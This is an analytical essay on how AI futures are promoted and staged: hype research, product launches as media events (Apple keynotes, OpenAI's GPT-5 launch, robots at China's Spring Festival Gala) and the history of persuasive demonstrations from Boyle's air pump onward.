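In what Hepp calls "circular amplification", the Hacks/Hackers newsletter reported what local groups were doing, which made those activities more prominent among members and outsiders, while other pioneer communities circulated similar ideas. One of them is Reboot, a Bay Area group that publishes its own magazine and newsletter. Hepp does not claim that Hacks/Hackers predicted or invented AI journalism.

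The figures are good evidence that Hacks/Hackers took up AI early, since half its newsletters covered the subject more than three years before ChatGPT. They are much weaker evidence that the network influenced journalism. Hepp could not establish how many people read the newsletter, and the number of issues fell from 55 in 2021 to 22 in 2023, while the share devoted to AI was growing. ChatGPT was famous by then, so the newsletter may have been following the news industry. To test whether the network had influence, a researcher could compare newsrooms that had contact with it before 2022 with similar ones that had none.

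### Quiet and loud futuring

Hepp's most recent work moves from journalism to "quiet futuring", the discussions of AI groups in the Bay Area. According to ZeMKI, he argues that research has concentrated on the "loud futuring" of the large technology companies, although the quieter groups belong to the same "imaginative landscape". Hepp finds that these groups' visions form a coherent whole, even though they can look fragmented or contradictory. The three dominant themes are job losses, competition between countries, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

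The companies also talk about AGI. In February 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a plan for AGI that called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important project in human history. Company leaders may have taken up ideas from the groups around them, or the groups may have been reacting to the companies. Both are plausible in a region where the same people may work in a laboratory and attend discussion evenings. Only dated records of who said what could show who influenced whom.

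### How companies describe the future

Telecommunications companies promoted their visions of the future well before chatbots appeared. In *A Discursive Approach to Mediatisation*, Fast (2018) studied 81 annual reports from IBM (US), Huawei (China) and Ericsson (Sweden), the oldest from 1970, along with advertisements, blog posts and other web material. She found that the companies presented mobile media as indispensable.

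These texts presented change as coming from nature more than from the companies. Huawei traced its "Better Connected World" to an enduring human drive to connect, and Ericsson promised that mobile broadband would narrow social and geographical gaps. The photographs were less universal, mostly showing prosperous office workers in big cities, while villagers in poorer countries tended to appear under headings such as social responsibility.

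Huawei also told businesses in 2015 that "those who fail to go digital will perish". This is a blunt example of van Lente's requirement. A reader who believes the only alternative is ruin has no reason to ask whether going digital is worth the money.

Fast points out that scholars of mediatization, like the companies, describe media as increasingly indispensable, though critical scholars pay more attention to the drawbacks, such as work that intrudes on family life. This resemblance is a little awkward for the theory, because a scholar who agrees with a telephone company that nobody can live without a phone needs evidence that doesn't come from the company. Fast's own evidence concerns what the companies wrote. Annual reports are addressed largely to investors, and she did not examine whether investors or anyone else were persuaded.

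*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from late 2024, one of them by Altman, and argues that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic present AGI through much the same rhetorical structure, despite real differences in execution. Barkett draws on the concept of a "vanguard vision", a future that a small group promotes before the wider society shares it. Comparing two essays can show a resemblance, but not how widely either vision has spread.

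### How chatbots became hyped

In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis followed the expectations around chatbots from November 2022 to August 2024, using three sets of sources. The first was the websites of six chatbots, including old versions from the Internet Archive. The second was posts, blog entries and statements by 17 prominent technology figures, all men, among them Altman, Bill Gates and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The third was *The New York Times*, where searches for "ChatGPT", "LLM" (large language model) and "chatbot" returned 97, 46 and 723 articles. Bareis removed duplicates and unrelated items by hand, concentrated on articles about what chatbots could do, and kept 86. He then looked for the metaphors, stories and images that gave the material its emotional force.

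Bareis identifies four building blocks of the hype. In the earliest, which he calls "strategic ignorance", companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge when they were programs that produced likely sequences of words. OpenAI's page invited people to "Ask me anything", although ChatGPT could not yet look anything up. The next is "the weird and eerie". Elon Musk called ChatGPT "scary good", and the *Times* reporter Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife for it. Bareis argues that such alarm, like praise, fed the hype.

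"The battle" is the story of a race between technology giants. In one *Times* article Hinton, who then worked at Google, said that the company could not simply let Bing replace Google's search engine. Other people's expectations of Microsoft's product had become a requirement for Google. Bareis notes, however, that the newspaper used battle language more than the chief executives did. Google's Sundar Pichai told the *Times* that talk of a "race" sometimes worried him.

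The last block, "crossing the line of the normal", concerns salvation and apocalypse. In March 2023 technology figures and AI experts signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, but none of the companies did. Two months later another statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted it in a speech that September. Bareis objects that these warnings drew attention to a speculative catastrophe and away from who owns the models and data.

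Bareis uses this material to define hype as a social dynamic that people create when they stage and circulate, with emotion, an attractive claim about how valuable something will become. The claim is implausible and opportunistically exaggerated. He compares the people who start hype, whom he calls "hypers", to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "bullshitter": they don't exactly lie, but they don't care whether what they say is true. Bareis thinks this indifference separates them from pioneer communities, which want to shape the future and not merely exploit it. Hypers also need an audience, so he holds journalists, politicians and ordinary users partly responsible.

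### Problems with this account

The study shows that all four building blocks existed, but not how common they were. Bareis chose the 86 articles by hand from 866 search results in one newspaper. He favoured articles about chatbots' abilities, which were probably more enthusiastic in tone than, for example, a business report on OpenAI's finances. He illustrates each block with quotations and headlines but does not count how many articles contain it. Another researcher might have chosen a less enthusiastic sample from the same results.

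Bareis's study also has no comparison case, although he mentions a suitable one. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot, released in August 2022, gave wrong answers and flopped. ChatGPT also gave wrong answers and came from a much smaller company, yet it became a sensation. If the building blocks cause hype, they should be scarce in what Meta and the press said about BlenderBot. If they are just as common there, something else must explain the difference, perhaps the quality of ChatGPT's answers. The websites raise a similar question, because Bareis observes in a footnote that the pages for Google's Gemini, IBM's WatsonX and the French company Mistral's Le Chat avoided exaggerated promises. Half of the companies in his sample therefore did without "Ask me anything" or its equivalent.

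The claim about motives is harder to support. Public statements can show that Altman or Musk made a dramatic prediction, but they can't show that either man didn't care whether it was true. The list of 17 also mixes executives who sell AI with researchers such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose warnings could have hurt the industry. *Negotiating the Future of AI*, a dissertation on Germany, the United States and China, starts from a more balanced picture in which industry, government, universities, media and civil society negotiate the future of AI.

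Some of Bareis's technical claims are also outdated. He writes that language models are not designed to represent the world, that all their output is fictional, and that their trouble with facts and logic is therefore unsurprising. This was a fair warning to someone who used ChatGPT as an encyclopedia in 2022, but it is wrong about how well such systems can handle logic. By the end of 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and proof-checking software had confirmed some of the proofs. Evidently, one can't tell how well a model can reason from a description of how it chooses its next word. His claim about facts holds up better, since even leading models still often guess when they don't know an answer.

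A charge of "strategic ignorance" therefore needs to specify when the claim was made. OpenAI's invitation to ask anything oversold its product in early 2023. The same words on a chatbot's page in 2026 would exaggerate less, and a critic who treated them as equally empty would be underestimating the product.

### The dispute over Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within five days. People interested in AI commented widely, and much of what they wrote was about the future of the technology rather than Altman. Stanusch and Rogers (2026), in *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, collected about 1,900 posts from LinkedIn and 1,700 from X. They mapped the links between hashtags, mentions and reposts, then closely read a selection of prominent posts.

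Stanusch and Rogers identify three prominent portrayals of AI on LinkedIn. They use "longtermism", usually the name of a moral view that gives great weight to the distant future, for posts about AGI, extinction and the need to align machines with human values. "Techno-hagiography" covers posts that portrayed Altman as a lone genius or returning hero, in one case as a sort of Hercules. "Regulatory ambivalence" covers posts by people who wanted AI to be governed but doubted that governments were competent to do it.

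Stanusch and Rogers argue that people use these pictures to deal with criticism in two ways. In "premediation", they speak as if a particular future had already arrived, so that present harms seem minor beside it. In "preclusion", they admit that a problem exists but present the industry as the best party to solve it. For instance, someone worried about biased software might hear that superintelligence is the real danger (premediation), or that AI companies already have their best people working on bias (preclusion).

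The posts from X included more resistance. Some people demanded urgent government regulation, and others criticised the dominance of white men in the industry. Stanusch and Rogers conclude that the industry does not yet have a monopoly on the future.

This difference between the platforms may be partly due to how the researchers collected the posts. They searched LinkedIn for Altman's name. On X, they collected posts from people who worked at organisations found through Google searches for terms such as "AI justice", "AI ethics" and "AI harms", which was bound to turn up critics. LinkedIn is full of job-seekers and people selling courses, so a post that praises Altman may reflect its writer's career plans more than the industry's view. The study does show that the arguments were circulating during those weeks, and that a quarrel over one executive gave people an occasion to repeat them.

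### When a bold forecast comes true

Most of this research treats large promises as suspect, though some have come true. At the European Union's annual budget conference in May 2025, von der Leyen made a promise specific enough to check. She said that "we" had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but now "expect this to happen already next year". Scientists and campaign groups accused her of hyping AI, and Bareis cites the speech as a sign that politicians had adopted the industry's story.

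She named 2026 as the year. In mathematics, AI went beyond approaching human reasoning that year and solved problems that the best human specialists had failed to solve. On that measure she was right, and the older estimate was wrong by more than two decades. But her forecast was too sweeping, because human reasoning also includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge and handling tasks with no clear right answer, and AI remained much less reliable at these.

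Her critics were not necessarily unreasonable in 2025. They were entitled to ask what evidence she had, because a forecast can come true even if the person who made it had poor evidence. Other promises from the same years can't be checked. Musk wrote in 2022 that "dangerously strong AI" was not far off, but he didn't say how strong it would be or when it would arrive. Altman said the benefits could be so good that he found them hard to imagine, a claim that no event could contradict.

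This creates a difficulty for Bareis's definition, which requires hype to be exaggerated and implausible. A researcher who applies it has to judge the technology before studying the talk about it, and may judge wrongly. The media scholar Peter Vasterman argued in 2005 that exaggeration does not belong in a definition of media hype. Bareis rejects this because he thinks exaggeration is essential to hype. But Vasterman's approach has a practical advantage for AI, because a researcher can measure a wave of attention first and then check each promise against what happened.

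A successful forecast doesn't prove foresight when the people who made it had some power to bring it about, as with Moore's law. The companies that promised machines able to reason also spent heavily on building them, and investors paid because they believed the promise.

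## Product launches as media events

After raising expectations for months, many technology firms reveal a product on a single day and try to get everyone to pay attention at once. Dayan and Katz (1992), in *Media Events*, described how television sometimes achieved this with royal weddings, papal visits and the moon landing. Rauchfleisch and colleagues apply the concept of media events to product launches, including the release of ChatGPT. However, a product launch has less claim on public attention than a state funeral, so it may not meet every part of Dayan and Katz's definition.

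### What makes a media event

Dayan and Katz studied about a dozen occasions, among them John F. Kennedy's funeral and the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's 1977 journey to Jerusalem. Television interrupted its routine to show these events live, and in the most typical cases every channel did so. The organisers, usually public bodies outside the media such as a parliament or a palace, planned and advertised the events in advance. Journalists put aside their critical tone and spoke with reverence. The events were supposed to be historic and to bring people together. Huge audiences watched, often in groups, and told one another that they had to watch.

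An occasion needs all of these features to qualify. Kennedy's assassination also interrupted normal broadcasting, but broadcasters hadn't planned for it, so Dayan and Katz call it a great news event rather than a media event. A popular soap opera may hold as many viewers, but it has no ceremony. Dayan and Katz also allow for failures, such as a planned ceremony that does not excite the public.

Media events follow three scripts. In a contest, such as a World Cup or a presidential debate, evenly matched rivals compete under agreed rules. In a conquest, a hero attempts something that seemed impossible, such as landing on the moon. The coronation script, which also covers weddings and funerals, follows tradition, and the suspense is over whether the ritual will go smoothly. Dayan and Katz link these scripts to the sociologist Max Weber's three sources of authority: rules, charisma and tradition.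 One story can use all three, as when the United States competed with the Soviet Union in space, reached the moon, and honoured its astronauts with parades.

Product launches borrow from the scripts of conquest, contest and coronation. A presenter who announces a breakthrough claims a conquest, a chart comparing the product with its rivals suggests a contest, and an event held every September begins to develop its own traditions, as coronations have.

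### Staged for the media, or across many media

The American historian Daniel Boorstin called staged occasions "pseudo-events" in *The Image*, first published in the early 1960s. According to the definition reproduced in *Pseudo-Events & Extravagances*, a pseudo-event has an ambiguous relation to reality, and its organisers plan it mainly so that the media will report it and usually hope it will be self-fulfilling. Boorstin's example is a hotel that celebrates its thirtieth anniversary to show that it is a distinguished institution, and becomes one partly because of the celebration.

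The same occasion can fit both concepts. *Pseudo-Events & Extravagances* dismisses American presidential debates as spectacle because the organisers settle the format, lighting and timing beforehand. Dayan and Katz recognise that debates are staged, but they count them as contests because a debate makes partisans listen to the other side. The disagreement is about whether a staged occasion can accomplish anything besides publicity.

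Dayan and Katz say that their media events, such as Kennedy's funeral, would presumably happen without a television audience. This offers a useful test for product launches. Without an audience, Apple would still have sold the iPhone, but it would hardly have held an event to unveil it. By this test, a launch is closer to the party at Boorstin's hotel. It differs from that party in that customers can eventually buy the product and find out whether the claims were true.

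Hepp and Couldry (2009), in *Media Events in a Global Age*, question the assumption that such events bring a whole society together around a shared centre. They also find the three scripts too narrow, and cite Gabriel Weimann's proposal to add a fourth, "coercion", for terrorism staged for the media. They redefine media events as "situated, thickened, centering performances of mediated communication" that have a common theme, cross different media and reach many diverse audiences. "Thickened" means, roughly, that communication concentrates on one subject for a while. Under this definition, an event does not have to be live, reverent or on television.

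A launch easily meets this definition, since people may follow it through a stream, a news story or a friend's joke. But so do many other events, including the book's own cases of *Celebrity Big Brother*, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a Catholic youth festival. The stricter definition is more useful for identifying what is unusual about a launch, because a launch can fail to meet it in several specific ways.

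### An Apple keynote from rumour to reaction

Apple's launches became the model for the industry under Steve Jobs. In a 2011 article, the management scholars Abz Sharma and David Grant analysed three of his performances using the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between a front region, where people perform, and a back region, where they prepare (abstract reproduced in Social Science Space, *Narrative, drama and charismatic leadership*, 2011).

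A launch begins in the back region, with secrecy. strategy+business' *The Stagecraft of Steve Jobs* describes how Jobs and his aides worked to suppress leaks after he returned to Apple in 1997. Secrecy protected the company's trade secrets and made people curious, even when it was imperfect. Before the January 2007 event, analysts and bloggers passed around rumours of a phone, which brought Apple more attention than ever. Such leaks reduce the company's control over the story but give people something to speculate about. They also mean the audience will be disappointed if the rumoured product doesn't appear.

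The launch invitation directs this curiosity toward a set date. Apple typically sends reporters the date and a short, cryptic phrase or picture. Editors can then assign staff, enthusiasts can keep the morning free, and both can publish guesses about what the phrase or picture means. Dayan and Katz observed the same anticipation before royal weddings and Olympic Games.

Jobs opened the 2007 keynote by saying, "We're going to make history together today." Such a claim to historic importance is a standard criterion for a media event. He then made the audience wait through sales figures for the iPod and the iTunes store. After a pause, he announced that Apple would reinvent the phone, and people laughed when the screen showed an iPod with an old rotary dial. The joke worked because everyone had heard the rumours, so the months of speculation became part of the show. Jobs then took the real phone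 out of his pocket, to gasps, and said he would leave it there for now. By the time he began an hour-long demonstration of its features, few people were likely to leave.

Wenzel and Koch (2017), in *Strategy as staged performance*, studied videos of Apple keynotes to see how speakers combine words and movement. They identify four practices (referencing, relating, demarcating and mystifying) and two kinds of gesture. "Leaping" gestures are excited and point forward, while "levelling" gestures are calm. In the Strategic Management Society's *Keynote Speeches*, Wenzel explains that a good speaker uses them to make a product seem both new and familiar. Jobs called the iPod touch revolutionary but told people who had used an iPhone that they would feel at home with it. The claim of novelty gives people a reason to watch, and the comparison helps them imagine using the product. Wenzel adds that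 audiences know a keynote is staged and may not believe a speaker who only makes grand claims.

The script can also break down. When Bill Gates, then head of Apple's rival Microsoft, appeared at the 1997 event, the crowd booed. Jobs departed from his prepared remarks and urged Apple's followers to give up their quarrel with Microsoft, and they eventually applauded. Sharma and Grant treat this as charismatic leadership, and it is also the closest any of these launches came to Dayan and Katz's message of reconciliation. Applause is weak evidence of persuasion, though, since the final standing ovation in 2007 started with employees in the front row and then spread.

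After the keynote, Apple usually lets invited reporters and video creators handle the product. Some receive one to review before it goes on sale, provided they publish nothing until an agreed time. Many reviews then appear at once, which gives the product a second round of attention weeks after the keynote.

The date of sale affects how long this attention lasts. The iPhone reached American shops in late June 2007, almost six months after Jobs unveiled it. A long gap prolongs anticipation but also gives rivals time to respond and customers time to grow impatient. Apple showed its first watch in September 2014 but did not sell it until the following year. Dowd (2014) found that the wait and faults in Apple's live stream were among the most discussed topics online.

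### What people posted during the keynotes

Audiences are sometimes more interested in other parts of a launch than in its intended climax. During the March 2012 iPad event, Twitter posts peaked just after Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, gave the price of $499, according to MacRumors' *Apple's iPad Announcement Measured in Tweets* (2012). The unveiling itself caused a smaller spike. Unlike people watching a coronation, the audience was evidently deciding what to buy as well as enjoying a show.

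*Extracting and evaluating conversational patterns in social media* (Lipizzi, Iandoli and Ramirez Marquez, 2015) compares how people connected ideas in posts from a 72-hour window around an Apple launch and a Samsung launch. *Towards computational discourse analysis* (Gama Dessavre, Lipizzi and colleagues, 2016) follows the Twitter conversation during Apple's March 2015 keynote, treating Twitter as a "backchannel" where people comment on an event while it unfolds. Its method maps linked concepts in the posts and tracks how topics and sentiment change over time. Because the method does not assume that the people posting know one another, it suits an audience of strangers following the same event. Both papers mainly develop methods, so they cannot establish that a launch changed anyone's opinion.

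Simple counts are even less reliable. Adweek's *Twitter* gives more than 2.4 million posts for the September 2014 keynote, with a peak of 32,305 a minute. Shiny Shiny's *Tweets about the Apple event were down 85% on last year* (2015) gives 718,000 for the same event, and Dowd gives about 300,000. Social Media Today put the September 2015 event at 1.2 million posts, 23 per cent below the year before, which implies about 1.6 million for 2014. The highest figure is eight times the lowest, presumably because the analysts used different search terms and time windows. Shiny Shiny also miscalculated the fall. The March 2015 keynote drew 388,710 posts, which is 46 per cent fewer than 718,000, not 85 per cent. Finding out whether interest in launches is declining would require a series of counts made the same way each time by a single analyst.

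### How closely the keynote fits

| Criterion | Apple keynote | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Everyone can watch at a set hour, but since 2020 Apple has mostly streamed pre-recorded films | Partial |
| Planned and announced | Apple names the date in advance | Full |
| Interrupts routine | Enthusiasts and technology reporters stop work, while television channels carry on | Partial |
| Organised outside the media | Apple is not a broadcaster, but it now films and streams its own event | Weak |
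| Ceremonial and "historic" | Presenters speak of history and revolution, while reporters remain free to mock | Partial |
| Reconciling | Rare, with 1997 as the exception | Weak |
| Large audience that feels obliged to watch | The audience is large, but mainly enthusiasts feel obliged | Partial |

Dayan and Katz thought part of the tension of live television came from knowing that something could go wrong. Apple's move from live keynotes to recorded films removes that risk, although people still watch at the same time, which makes the keynote closer to a film premiere.

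The weak fit on organisation matters more. In Dayan and Katz's account, an independent broadcaster decides whether a ceremony deserves special treatment, which gives the public some protection from governments that would like frequent celebrations of themselves. A company that streams its own launch doesn't need a broadcaster's approval. Reporters can ignore or criticise the launch, but they can't stop it from being shown. In 1992, Dayan and Katz worried that the emotions media events arouse would attract commercial organisers, and that the form might not survive their involvement.

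### OpenAI's twelve days

OpenAI repeated the keynote format on twelve consecutive weekdays, from 5 to 20 December 2024. It streamed one announcement a day, mostly with a few employees sitting around a table. It began with a $200-a-month subscription and the full version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Over the following days it introduced Sora, which makes videos from written descriptions, and a telephone number for talking to ChatGPT. The last stream previewed o3, a stronger model that only selected safety testers could try.

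A series like this gives people a reason to come back and keeps the company in the news for more than two weeks. The disadvantage is that a telephone number gets the same kind of slot as a major model. By the second week, the stream had become part of its followers' routine. It also had to compete for attention with Google, which announced its new model, Gemini 2.0, on 11 December.

The most disruptive episode came in late November, before the series began, when people testing Sora published a link that let anyone use it and accused OpenAI of using artists to improve its image. OpenAI quickly shut off access. McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024), in *(Un)stable diffusions*, call launches like these "strategic spectacles" and point out that the protesters took advantage of the publicity around the upcoming launch. Apple's leaks had mostly added to the anticipation Jobs wanted, but the Sora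 testers used the anticipation around OpenAI's launch to criticise the company.

McKelvey and colleagues argue that a launch lets the public participate without power, since people may play with a product but had no say in its design. This seems true of most launches, but eight months later OpenAI's users forced the company to reverse part of a launch.

### The launch of GPT-5

On 6 August 2025 OpenAI advertised a livestream for the next day, spelling the word with a 5 in place of the "s". People had been expecting GPT-5 for more than two years, and the company had given some developers and writers early access so that their verdicts could appear at launch.

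During the stream, OpenAI showed a bar chart of scores on a programming test. GPT-5 without extended reasoning scored 52.8 per cent, but its bar was taller than the one for an older model that scored 69.1 per cent. Another older model scored 30.8 per cent, and its bar was the same height as the one for 69.1. A second chart, showing how often models deceived users, also had bars that didn't match their numbers. Viewers posted screenshots within minutes. Altman called it a "mega chart screwup", and OpenAI put correct versions in its written announcement.

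The mistakes were already in the prepared slides, but because the presentation was live, the audience saw them before anyone could correct them. They were more damaging to OpenAI's claim than a verbal slip would have been, because the charts were supposed to be the evidence that GPT-5 had beaten its predecessors.

The way OpenAI released the model caused a larger problem. The company made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which many people had been using, from the menu. Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner and relied on it for company or creative work. They protested on Reddit and elsewhere, and some described the change as losing a friend. Altman answered questions on Reddit the day after the launch, and within days paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o again. OpenAI permanently removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

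In 2002, Steve Jobs held a mock funeral for Mac OS 9, Apple's outdated operating system, with organ music, smoke and a black casket that rose through the floor. The software developers in the hall laughed and then observed a moment of silence. They were mostly ready to move on, and they could keep using the old system on their own computers. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, its users at first could not keep using the old model, because it ran on the company's machines and OpenAI could remove it overnight.

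Katz and Liebes (2007), in *‘No More Peace!’*, write that a media event succeeds only if organisers, broadcasters and audiences all agree that it deserves special attention. The GPT-5 launch shows that audiences can agree to watch without agreeing with what the organiser does. OpenAI got the attention but then had to give way to a revolt over GPT-4o. Better staging might have prevented the chart errors, but the revolt was about the product, as were some other complaints. Altman said that the system for choosing between GPT-5's faster and slower modes had failed on the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

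### Robots at the Spring Festival Gala

China's makers of humanoid robots have reached a much larger audience by taking part in the state broadcaster's Spring Festival Gala. The gala has aired every Lunar New Year's Eve since 1983, and many families leave it on while they eat and talk. The broadcaster said the 2025 gala had about a 79 per cent share of live television viewing.

On 28 January 2025, sixteen H1 robots from the Hangzhou company Unitree performed a folk dance at the gala. They wore flowered jackets and spun handkerchiefs alongside human dancers. On 16 February 2026, the programme included robots from Unitree, Galbot, Noetix and MagicLab. Unitree's robots performed martial arts with swords and staffs close to a group of children.

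The gala meets nearly all of Dayan and Katz's criteria. It is planned, festive and widely watched, and it celebrates national unity. The main difficulty is again who organises it, since the state owns the broadcaster. Dayan and Katz anticipated this, noting that a state-run broadcaster may be indistinguishable from the organisers. In their terms, Unitree's robots appeared at a society's ceremonial centre, a setting the company could not have created with its own keynote.

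Viewers who came for the songs and sketches see the robots as well, so the companies reach people who don't care about technology. But the companies give up the rest of the launch script. They can't stop the show to state a price or compare their machine with a rival's, and the robots have only a few minutes between other acts. The performance associates the robots with the holiday and with national progress, and the companies rely on news reports, online clips and shops to sell them. Unitree's four-legged robots had already danced at the 2021 gala, dressed as oxen for the Year of the Ox. By 2026 a robot on stage was no longer a surprise, and the companies had to offer harder tricks.

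### When launches become routine

The gala airs every year and still interrupts ordinary life, because the holiday it marks does too. Sport is similar. *The routinization of media events* (2023) describes major sports broadcasts as a sequence of routine mega-events that now anchor traditional television. Frequency alone therefore doesn't prevent a broadcast from being a media event. People can arrange their lives around a final every summer if they know when it is and expect others to watch.

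AI launches have no such calendar. On 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released two models that anyone could download, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and Google DeepMind presented Genie 3, which generates interactive worlds. Few people outside the industry could have stopped work for each launch, and there is no sign that many did. Katz and Liebes gave a partly similar explanation for the decline of television ceremonies. Channels had multiplied and no longer joined together, live pictures had lost their novelty, and viewers had grown used to interruption.

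Couldry and Hepp (2017), in *The continuing lure of the mediated centre in times of deep mediatization*, conclude that the original definition of media events needs rethinking now that audiences are more fragmented and media rely on data. *Media and events after Media Events* suggests that ordinary people now help to create these events, which broadcasters once created from above. This fits August 2025, when users turned OpenAI's planned GPT-5 event into one about GPT-4o.

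Most AI launches are not media events in the strict sense. The largest Apple keynotes came fairly close, and the robots took part in an event that did qualify, but it was someone else's. Hepp and Couldry's broader definition covers a launch like GPT-5's, but it hardly covers a minor model update that only specialists discuss.

Software companies can also interrupt people in a way that Dayan and Katz had no reason to consider, by changing a product people already use. A television ceremony replaced the evening's programmes, but uninterested viewers could switch it off. Someone who had never heard of the GPT-5 stream could open ChatGPT that week to continue a conversation and find a different model answering.

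## How demonstrations persuade

A demonstration shows a technology at work, arranged so that an audience draws a conclusion about what it can do. Examples include Steve Jobs presenting the first iPhone's features on stage and a forty-second clip of a chatbot marking an essay. Most people can't test a new technology properly before they form a view of it, but they have good reason to want more than its maker's word. A demonstration seems to let them judge for themselves.

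Suppose a head teacher watches a company's clip of its chatbot giving one essay a sensible mark. The clip leaves out the other essays the company tried, the instructions an employee typed beforehand and whatever an editor cut. The head teacher concludes that the chatbot could mark the school's own essays next term. That may be true, and the clip may contain nothing false, but how well it supports the conclusion depends mostly on what was left out.

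### The air pump and its witnesses

The natural philosopher Robert Boyle had a similar problem around 1660, when he wanted people who had never seen his air pump to believe what happened inside it. *Seeing and Believing* (Shapin and Schaffer, 1985) describes how he tried to persuade them. The pump was a glass globe from which an operator drew the air with a piston. It leaked, and the glass tended to crack, so Boyle patched it with a paste. Anyone who doubted that the pump was airtight could doubt every result it produced, as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes did.

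Boyle compared experiments to criminal trials, in which two witnesses could be enough to convict a man of murder. He therefore wanted as many witnesses as possible. Members of the Royal Society, the London scientific body to which he belonged, watched experiments in its meeting rooms, and some of those present signed a register. Boyle also published instructions so that others could build a pump and see for themselves. Hardly anyone managed it, and by the mid-1670s he doubted that many of his experiments would ever be repeated.

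Most of Boyle's witnesses were readers. He wrote long, detailed reports of his experiments and commissioned equally detailed engravings, one of which showed a mouse lying dead in the air pump's glass globe. Shapin and Schaffer call the effect "virtual witnessing", because readers who could picture an experiment vividly enough no longer felt the need to attend or repeat it. They consider this the most powerful of Boyle's methods because there was no limit to the number of readers.

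Virtual witnesses have to trust the person who describes the scene. Boyle tried to earn this trust by reporting failures, including days when the pump leaked, to show readers that he wasn't hiding awkward results, though he still chose which failures to report.

People now encounter AI systems in much the same ways as Boyle's contemporaries encountered his air pump. Some attend a launch, many try a chatbot, and others watch a video or read a reporter's description. Trying a chatbot is far easier than repeating Boyle's experiments was for his readers, at least when the company opens access. But launch videos seldom show a system's failures, whereas Boyle reported that his pump leaked.

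Demonstrations of the air pump were also shows. In 1664, when the Royal Society expected a visit from the king, the architect Christopher Wren worried about what to show him. A serious experiment might be too dull, and mere tricks would embarrass the Society. Wren wanted something in between that would surprise the king and have an obvious use "without a lecture". People who plan keynotes today have the same task.

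### Experiments and displays

Boyle's contemporaries distinguished between "trying" an experiment and "showing" it. Shapin, in *The House of Experiment in Seventeenth-Century England*, follows Robert Hooke, the Royal Society's curator of experiments, who tried experiments in his own rooms and took them to the Society's meetings once they worked. A failed trial could mean that the equipment was faulty or that the theory was wrong, but when a show failed, the members blamed Hooke and told him to practise at home.

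This custom could lead people to dismiss a real discovery. The Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens had found that water purged of air bubbles stayed up in a tube when it should have fallen according to Boyle's theory. When Hooke produced the same effect in London, the Society's leaders decided that his pump leaked. They accepted the effect only after Boyle had seen it himself and Huygens had come to London and produced it before witnesses.

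In a 1988 article, the British sociologist Harry Collins applied a similar distinction to modern public tests. In an experiment, specialists don't yet know the outcome and may disagree about what it means. In a display, the organisers already know the outcome and want it to convince an audience. Spectators who mistake a display for an experiment are misled, because they take a rehearsed result for a real test and don't hear the doubts that specialists would raise.

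Collins's main example is a staged train crash. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy steel flasks, and many people didn't believe the flasks were safe. In July 1984 the board drove a diesel train into a flask at 100 miles an hour. According to Discover, 1,500 guests watched, and the flask lost only 0.26 of its 100 pounds of pressure. Collins and Pinch (2002) report in *Crash!* that millions more saw the crash live or on the news. The board's chairman, Walter Marshall, said on camera that anyone who still had doubts was "not going to be convinced by anything".

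The crash showed that one flask survived one collision, but Marshall wanted viewers to infer that the flasks in general were safe. The environmental group Greenpeace did not dispute that the flask had survived, but objected that the locomotive had a relatively soft nose and that the flask was a stronger type than many in use. The board's engineers had already done impact tests and calculations, so they had good reason to expect the flask to survive.

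In December of the same year, American government agencies crashed an unmanned airliner in the Californian desert to test a fuel additive that was supposed to prevent fireballs. Television viewers saw a huge fireball and concluded that the additive was useless. But the aircraft had come down off course, and a steel post meant to rip open a wing had cut into an engine. Some specialists thought the fire was milder than ordinary fuel would have produced. The crash was a real experiment, but the public read it as a failed display. Collins and Pinch conclude in *The Golem at Large* that the safety lessons of both crashes were less clear than they appeared.

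AI companies run both experiments and displays, sometimes with the same system. Engineers are experimenting when they test a new model on a thousand problems it hasn't seen. A presenter who later shows an audience one of the problems the model solved is giving a display, even if it solves the problem again live.

### The theatre of use

Commercial demonstrations usually also aim to let people imagine using the product. Wally Smith, who interviewed experienced demonstrators of business software for a 2009 article, calls this a "theatre of use". The demonstrator acts out a workplace that does not exist yet. She might play a clerk who receives an urgent order and handles it in three clicks. The software really is running, but the clerk, the customer and the order are fictional, and the audience has to keep track of what is real.

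The audience therefore learns that the software can carry out these three steps, but buyers may also come away with the mistaken idea that the job involves nothing else. In the demonstration, no one phones to change the order, and the customer's name is never misspelt.

According to the ASA Culture Section's *New Book Summary* (2021), *The Demonstration Society* by the French sociologist Claude Rosental treats public demonstrations as a basic form of exchange as well as a means of proof. The book covers influencers' make-up videos, street protests and North Korean displays of military might. Rosental's *Demonstration Dynamics at a High-Tech Event* (2023) applies this approach to a 2020 investment summit in Jerusalem, which had more than 23,000 registered participants and included a session advertised with popcorn and the line "No Pitches, just Wow".

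At that session, the head of a start-up presented software that turns a Wi-Fi box into a radar able to detect people's movements. Rosental timed the presentation at 10 minutes and 50 seconds. The demonstration, in which the system detected an old man's fall and called his family and an ambulance, took 3 minutes and 9 seconds. The speaker talked for the rest of the time, leaving out the scientific details and moving on from care of the elderly to home security, smart cities and counting how many people are watching a television.

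The audience saw the system detect a fall, but not how often it calls an ambulance for someone who has dropped onto a sofa, which a family would need to know. The speaker also mentioned counting television viewers, without demonstrating it. This claim probably gained some credibility from the successful demonstration a few minutes earlier.

People at the summit also wanted different things from the same short demonstrations. Entrepreneurs wanted money and customers, while investors wanted help choosing between companies. Politicians could associate themselves with progress, and journalists got attractive pictures and an event to report. None of them needed a rigorous test, which may explain why they didn't ask for one. Rosental describes in detail how the demonstrations worked, but watching them can't establish what the investors believed afterwards or whether they invested.

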